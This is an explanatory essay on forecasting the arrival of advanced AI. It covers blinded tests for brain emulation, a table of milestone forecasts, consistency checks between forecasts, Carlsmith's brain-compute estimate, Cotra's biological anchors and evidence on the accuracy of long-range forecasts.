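Mapping cost need not be an obstacle for the worm. Mapping ten worms would cost about $300,000 at $100 per neuron, and mapping one would cost about $5 million even at the original project's price. These figures are rough because the cost per neuron varies between species, but they suggest that not knowing how to read a memory from a scan is a bigger problem than the scan's price.

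As written, the criterion is easy to pass by luck. The market requires only one animal, and with two possible smells, a model that had captured nothing of the training would choose correctly half the time. If the laboratory trained ten flies and assigned the smells by tossing a coin, such a model would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing all ten correctly.

The modellers could also mislead themselves. They have many values to choose, and if they know which smell the fly avoided, they may keep adjusting the model until it avoids the same one. To prevent this, the people who train the animals should keep that smell secret until the modellers submit a finished simulation. Untrained animals should go through the same procedure, to check whether the model has a built-in dislike of one of the smells.

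An emulation could pass even a properly blinded test with only a small part of the brain modelled correctly. If the memory is stored in a few hundred synapses, an accurate model of that circuit could be enough to reproduce it. Someone could also work out how to recognise the memory in a scan and program the response directly, as with the decoded human memories in the last section. Publishing the model would let others check for this, and testing several unrelated memories in the same animal would make it less likely that an emulation could pass by modelling one small circuit.

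A model with no plasticity could also pass, because it only has to reproduce what the animal had already learned. A tougher version of the test would train the simulated fly to avoid a third smell and compare its learning speed with that of real flies. Eon's virtual fly would fail this version because none of its connections can change.

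## What the milestones share and how they become AI timelines

The milestones range from a vote by a panel of experts to a test on a trained fly. The table compares the main ones and gives the latest forecast for each, mostly from Metaculus. A year or month listed on its own is a median.

| Event | Human baseline | Physical work? | Who decides | Latest forecast | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
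| Kurzweil–Kapor Turing test | Three foils | No | Three judges | 85% before 2030 (October 2025) | Open, final session due in 2029 |
| Long adversarial Turing test | Foils who are experts on AI | No | Metaculus, from a published test | May 2029 (October 2025) | Open, no known test |
| Parity exam | Three graduate students | No | An independent marker | 96% before 2040 (November 2025) | Open, no known exam |
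| Weakly general AI | Differs by task | No | Developers, or a vote if disputed | September 2027 (autumn 2026) | Open |
| General AI | Differs by task | Yes, a model car | Developers, or a vote | November 2030 (autumn 2026) | Open |
| HLMI | Workers at every task | Yes | Nobody | 2042 (December 2024) | Never resolves |
| Full automation of labour | Workers in every occupation | Yes | Nobody | 2098 (December 2024) | Never resolves |
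| Bostrom affirms AGI | Up to him | Up to him | Nick Bostrom | 20.5% by 2050 (October 2022) | Open |
| AGI by LEAP vote | 90th-percentile professionals of 2025 | No | A majority of panelists | 40% by 2050 (spring 2026) | Open |
| Automated coder | One company's software engineers | No | Nobody named | 2027 or earlier, by implication (November 2026) | Open |
| Whole brain emulation | A human brain | No | Unclear | November 2073 (November 2025) | Open, criteria unclear |

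The forecasts differ in age by up to four years. The superforecasters who estimated when Bostrom would affirm AGI stopped updating on October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Some of the gap between their answers and those from autumn 2026 is due to news from the intervening four years.

### How much comes from the definition

The same group can give very different forecasts depending on how the milestone is defined. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the superforecasters' median date for a system that passes a list of tests was 2060, meaning they gave it even odds by then. In the follow-up survey, they gave cheap AI that can replace human labour only a 13 percent chance by 2070. They gave a 3.8 percent chance by 2070 to "transformative AI", which the survey defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15 percent.

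Forecasters also disagree when the definition stays the same. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group made up largely of people early in their AI careers, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030 and 90 percent by 2040. AI Impacts used almost the same wording in its December 2024 survey of published researchers, and the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2042. The 12-year gap comes from who answered and how the organisers combined the answers.

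The tournament gives a larger example. Its organisers considered its list of tests harder than Metaculus' list for weakly general AI and easier than the one for general AI. In October 2022 the Metaculus medians for those two questions were 2028 and 2040, so Metaculus forecasters would presumably have given a date between them for the tournament's list. The superforecasters' date of 2060 was at least 20 years later than that. Both differences are smaller than the superforecasters' 90 percent interval, which ran from 2035 to 2120.

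Milestones that require physical work aren't always forecast to arrive later. The LEAP definition excludes physical work, yet its forecast is decades later than the one for general AI, which requires a machine to build a model car. LEAP's much stricter standard for mental work probably explains much of the gap, but we can't say how much because different people answered the two questions.

### Reading a median, or adding a lag

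A milestone's median forecast is the simplest date to use for AGI's arrival, but it is a poor date to plan around, even if the milestone is exactly what the reader means by AGI. In June 2026 the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was June 23, 2028, with a one-in-four chance of arrival by November 11, 2026. A regulator who needed two years to prepare, and started that day, would have had only an even chance of finishing in time. Some medians, like the LEAP panel's 2050, are also conditional on the event happening, and would be later if they included the chance that it never does.

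Another method is to add the expected wait between two milestones to the date of the first. In October 2025, 41 Metaculus forecasters expected AGI 1.33 years after the silver Turing test, and gave a three-in-four chance that the wait would be less than 2.84 years. Someone who counted GPT-4.5's 2025 results as a silver pass would therefore have expected AGI in 2026 or early 2027.

That is hard to reconcile with the forecast dates. In the same month, the median for weakly general AI was October 2027 and the median for general AI was June 2033, more than five and a half years later. A copy stored by Longterm Wiki in April 2026 shows a gap of about four years and four months, and by autumn the gap was a little over three years. Passing the silver test is one of the requirements for weakly general AI, so AI can't meet them all before it can pass the test. The wait from the silver test to general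 AI should therefore be at least as long as the wait from weakly general AI to general AI, not a fraction of it.

Part of the answer may be arithmetic, because the difference between two medians isn't always the median difference. For example, a forecaster might see three equally likely futures.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI | Wait in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First future | 2026 | 2027 | 1 |
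| Second future | 2028 | 2040 | 12 |
| Third future | 2031 | 2032 | 1 |
| Median | 2028 | 2032 | 1 |

The medians are four years apart, but the median wait is one year. Adding that wait to the first median, 2028, gives 2029, three years before the second median of 2032. The difference between the average dates does equal the average wait (four years and eight months here), but many of these forecasts have no defined average.

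This example depends on where the long wait falls. If we move it to the third future, where progress is slowest, general AI arrives in 2027, 2029 and 2043. Its median is then 2029, one year after the median for weakly general AI. Medians always add up like this when a later first milestone always comes with a longer wait. Real futures are probably closer to this pattern, since whatever delays the first system would tend to delay the second. Arithmetic therefore probably explains only a small part of the discrepancy. The 41 people who estimated the wait may have been more optimistic than the larger crowd, or the question may use a looser definition of AGI that doesn't involve a model car.

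### Checking the order

If one event requires everything that another does and something more, it can't be more likely to happen by any given date. An event also can't be more likely by 2070 than by 2100, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. These rules let us catch mistakes in forecasts that nobody can score yet.

Answers to the tournament's follow-up survey broke the second rule. The median superforecaster gave a 3 percent chance that world output would exceed its previous peak by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. But the superforecasters' median for transformative AI by 2070, which the survey defined by that same growth, was 3.8 percent. The AI experts' medians were 5 percent for the growth by 2100 and 15 percent for transformative AI by 2070. If everyone had answered consistently, the medians would have been consistent too, so at least one person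 in each group must have contradicted themselves. Most likely they reacted to the phrase "transformative AI" and paid little attention to the growth rate.

An earlier copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* has a similar problem. It lists a median of 42.2 months from weak AGI to the first superintelligent AI, but only 19.7 months to the first superintelligent oracle, an AI that just answers questions. A superintelligent oracle is itself a superintelligent AI, so it can't come almost two years before the first one unless the two questions define superintelligence differently.

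The order of the milestones can also supply a missing date. In November 2026 the AI Futures forecasters said they expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They treat the automated coder as an earlier stage, so to be consistent they must expect it by 2027. The table's date for the automated coder comes from this inference.

The rule applies only when one set of requirements contains the other. The list for weakly general AI includes Montezuma's Revenge, but the list for general AI does not, so a system could satisfy the general AI list first even though it sounds stricter. The rule also applies to what AI can do, not to when questions resolve, which can depend on whether anyone runs a test.

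### Emulation as a lower bound

Whole brain emulation can enter an AI timeline through the same rule. If an emulated human counts as human-level AI, then for any year $t$

$$P(\text{human-level AI by } t) \geq P(\text{emulation by } t).$$

Other routes to human-level AI can only add to the probability. Anyone who accepts the Metaculus median of November 2073 for emulation should therefore give human-level AI at least a 50 percent chance by then, and the lower quartile of January 2042 implies at least a 25 percent chance by then.

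Some definitions of human-level AI would not count every whole brain emulation. HLMI has to be cheaper than human workers, which rules out an emulation that costs thousands of dollars an hour. An emulation that ran very slowly, or reproduced only the rhythms of sleep, wouldn't meet most definitions either. Other forecasting questions exclude emulation explicitly. For example, Manifold's market on uploading before 2053 defines human-level AI as "non-brain-emulation AI".

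An argument by Daniel Eth partly solves this problem. He thinks emulation would come first only if researchers learned enough about neurons to copy them faithfully before anyone used that knowledge to build a different kind of brain-inspired AI. He put the chance of emulation coming first at about 3 percent, mostly in futures where both take a long time. If he is right, another kind of human-level AI will almost certainly exist by the time emulation works, and the bound roughly holds even for definitions that exclude emulations.

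The bound used to be more informative. In 2016 AI Impacts' combined forecast put HLMI at 2061, three years before the median among the successful runs in Sandberg's model of emulation. Today a 2073 median for emulation adds almost nothing, because most of the forecasts in the table give human-level AI more than a 50 percent chance by then. The bound still matters for people with very late AI dates. Someone who gives AGI a 13 percent chance by 2070 and also accepts the 2073 median needs to explain why emulations wouldn't count as AGI, and the best available answer is that they would cost too much.

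### Would emulation affect the AI transition?

Some researchers have hoped that emulation could also help by providing trusted people who could run as software and help make advanced AI safe. The philosopher Bradford Saad once thought emulations might help with alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. He is now pessimistic, partly because he thinks emulations are very unlikely to arrive in time.

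The 2026 case that emulation will hardly matter rests on the same point and on the claim that AGI wouldn't close the gap quickly. Even with superintelligent help, researchers would have to grow neurons for experiments, test the whole procedure on mice, and then prepare and scan a human brain. That might take six months if everything worked the first time, but would more likely take over a year. By then AI would have advanced further. Emulations would also be expensive. By one rough estimate, each would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, while thinking at most about five times as fast as a person. An emulation might not even preserve the scanned person's personality, since small errors in modelling how synapses change could alter it, just as drugs that slightly change the brain's chemistry can.

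One reply is that this assumes emulation research stays small. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* records a debate, in which Sandberg took part, about a much more ambitious plan that its organiser considered "huge if true". More money would certainly buy microscopes, but it would do less to speed up the chemistry of preparing tissue or fill the gaps in knowledge that have held up worm emulation for decades.

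A better reply is that governments or companies might stop AI development for years, which would give emulation time to catch up. The critics largely accept this but think that such a long pause is unlikely and that emulations would probably still not be useful enough.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that emulation research could make AI arrive sooner. Reproducing some of the brain's abilities in a computer is easier than reproducing all of them, so a project that solves between 5 and 95 percent of the problem might give AI developers useful ideas without producing an emulated person. One commenter mostly agreed, but made an exception for mapping the brain's connections, which he thought would do more good than harm. The effect on AI timelines may not be large, because recent progress in AI has come mainly from larger computers and better training methods,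 and very little from neuroscience.

### The brain as a measure of computing power

Forecasters can also use the brain as a reference point without copying it. If we knew how much computation a brain does, we could ask when AI developers will have that much computing power.

In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published the most thorough estimate, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of his methods counts the signals that pass through synapses. The brain has roughly $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signal a second, which makes $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ signals a second. If imitating the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOPs (floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps), the total is $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOPs a second.

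Another method uses the brain's energy consumption to limit how much computation it could be doing. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and erasing a bit at body temperature takes a minimum amount of energy, so the brain can erase at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ bits a second. Carlsmith concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOPs a second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than $10^{21}$ at less than 10 percent.

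Carlsmith's central estimate is for doing what the brain does, not for emulating it. It is a thousandth of Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for simulating every neuron's firing, and a ten-millionth of their figure for a model with electrical detail. A single H100 can already do about $10^{15}$ low-precision operations a second, so on Carlsmith's estimate what is missing is software. In modern AI, producing that software mostly means training, which takes far more computation than running the finished system.

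### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra used this idea to forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) explains her method and reviews how well the forecast has held up.

Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system. She used several reference points from biology, which she called anchors. A low one is the computation a brain does while growing up. At $10^{15}$ FLOPs a second for about 30 years, or $10^9$ seconds, that comes to $10^{24}$, ten times what GPT-3 needed in 2020. The highest is the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. The most important ones imagine a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and ask how much experience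 it would need. In simplified form,

$$C = F \times N \times H,$$

where $C$ is the training computation, $F$ is the network's FLOPs per second of experience, $N$ is the number of examples it has to learn from, and $H$ is how many seconds each example lasts. If the network can learn from one-second examples, $H$ is 1. If it has to see how an hour's work turns out, the total is 3,600 times larger, and if each example lasts a year it is about 30 million times larger.

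She then weighted the anchors to produce a probability distribution over $C$. Finally, she projected how much computation developers could afford each year, based on their spending, the price of computing and algorithmic progress (better methods that achieve the same result with fewer FLOPs). The chance of having enough computation by a given year is the share of the distribution that developers can afford by then. It was about 8 percent by 2030, 46 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100.

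Cotra didn't treat these figures as exact forecasts of transformative AI. She expected the model to overestimate its probability in the first few years, because data or testing might hold developers back even if they could afford the computation, and to underestimate it towards the end of the century, when somebody would probably have found another way to build it. By 2022 she had moved her own median estimate from about 2050 to 2040.

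### How the forecast aged

The model's largest error was in algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra expected it to make computation about 1.3 times as effective each year, while later data from Epoch show a factor of about 3. She had relied mainly on one study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, which means it fell by a factor of about 1.7 a year. She lowered that rate because researchers can tune their methods to a narrow benchmark but not to transformative AI. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part than on any other.

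To see how much this matters, suppose that transformative AI needs a trillion times as much effective computation as GPT-3, which is about the gap in the model, and that growth stays constant from 2020.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth as expected in 2020 | 3.6 times | 22 | 2042 |
| Only spending, prices and training time corrected | 4.7 times | 18 | 2038 |
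| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3 times | 13 | 2033 |
| Everything corrected | 10.7 times | 12 | 2032 |

Cotra's own date was later than 2042, partly because she didn't expect spending to keep growing so fast. But the full models behave much like this one. Tom Davidson's 2023 version, which added AI's contribution to AI research, moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's model in 2025, it gave 2030.

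Using the tournament superforecasters' estimates would have made Cotra's forecast worse. When the organisers kept her training requirements but replaced some of her other inputs with those estimates, the chance that the required computation would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46 to 20 percent, and the median moved to about 2080. The superforecasters' inputs implied slower growth than Cotra's, and growth has so far been much faster than theirs implied.

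Many critics attacked the anchors, which look arbitrary. Astral Codex Ten replies that the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized network learning from tasks of hours or days, barely changes the result. The strange anchors therefore did little harm, but the remaining one could still be wrong.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected to the whole method because he expected new ideas to change how much computation AI needs, making a figure taken from biology irrelevant. He argued that if the current approach wasn't going to work until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first. No such replacement has appeared, but he was right that dates in the 2050s looked too late. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that his criticism still holds because estimating the computation AGI requires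 was always the hard part and Cotra got it badly wrong. It adds that Kokotajlo, who praised the model, replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates in his version.

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that a complicated model like this may depend on just one or two numbers. He was mainly worried about Moore's law, the long-running fall in the price of computing, but he also pointed out how little work had gone into algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the related criticism that the model was overconfident because Cotra gave key growth rates single values instead of ranges. With a range for algorithmic progress, the model would probably have given a date as early as 2030 a probability above 8 percent.

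The corrected date of 2030 is weaker support for the method than it looks, because it matches what many other forecasters now believe but no transformative AI has arrived to confirm it. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary about tenfold depending on whether researchers measure an easy task or a hard one, so the new figure could be wrong too. We can be more confident that the low anchor is too low by itself, since developers trained models with more than $10^{24}$ FLOPs within a few years of GPT-3, and those models were not transformative.

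### How good are long-range forecasts?

Every timeline here assumes that people can usefully forecast events ten or more years away, but the evidence for this is thin. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* notes that optimists and pessimists usually each cite a few old predictions that support their view. It looks instead for studies that scored large collections of old forecasts. Many of those forecasts are too vague to score, and the report adds that even precise ones can become impossible to check.

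*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports a rare direct test of long-range forecasting. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. All the answers were known by 2022.

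Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it better than everyone else, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057 (lower is better). They also beat a formula that always predicted the true rate of change, which nobody could have known at the time. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise made no measurable difference. As forecasts reached further ahead, errors grew two and a half times as fast on borders as on proliferation.

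Tetlock and colleagues are rightly modest about these results. Only four of the people questioned in 1988 were nuclear specialists, and the scale was so coarse that 65 percent of the answers were zero. They also picked subjects that change slowly and have known warning signs, to give forecasters a fair chance. AI changes quickly, and human-level AI would be a first, so forecasters have no past rate to start from. The study shows that some 25-year forecasts can contain real information, but it gives little reason to think that forecasts about AI do.

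Its other lesson concerns how risk adds up. Someone who thinks an event has a chance $f$ of happening each year should give it a chance of

$$1 - (1 - f)^T$$

over $T$ years. If human-level AI had a steady 5 percent chance each year, it would have a 40 percent chance within ten years and 72 percent within 25. People often raise their estimates too little as the period gets longer, as though 5 percent a year were still only 10 or 15 percent after a decade. Tetlock explicitly reminded his participants that the chance over ten years can't be lower than the chance over five. The answers about transformative AI suggest that other surveys should do the same.

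AI systems might eventually make these forecasts better than people do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that by July 2026 the best systems would score about 31 on a Metaculus scale where top human forecasters score 36. Another Astral Codex Ten post argues that specialised systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* is more sceptical, noting that most claims of parity rely on backtesting, in which a system "forecasts" questions that have already resolved, and that live tests haven't reliably reproduced those results.

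Success on ordinary questions may not carry over to AI timelines. Many of the useful questions are conditional, such as how likely a catastrophe would be if human-level AI arrived by 2030. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Both people and machines have also repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, for example, leading forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous unsolved problems in mathematics, that year. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't fix this. The institute's researchers said the forecaster then just raises every estimate about AI without working out what fast progress would imply.

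There is no track record for forecasts decades ahead because the systems are too new. An ideal experiment would ask an AI to forecast recent events using only training data from before they happened. This would be backtesting over a much longer period, with the same weaknesses. The training data would have to be free of leaks about later events, and the questions couldn't give away the answers. For example, asking a model trained only on text up to 1995 when a computer would first hold a convincing five-minute conversation could reveal a good deal about what happened later.
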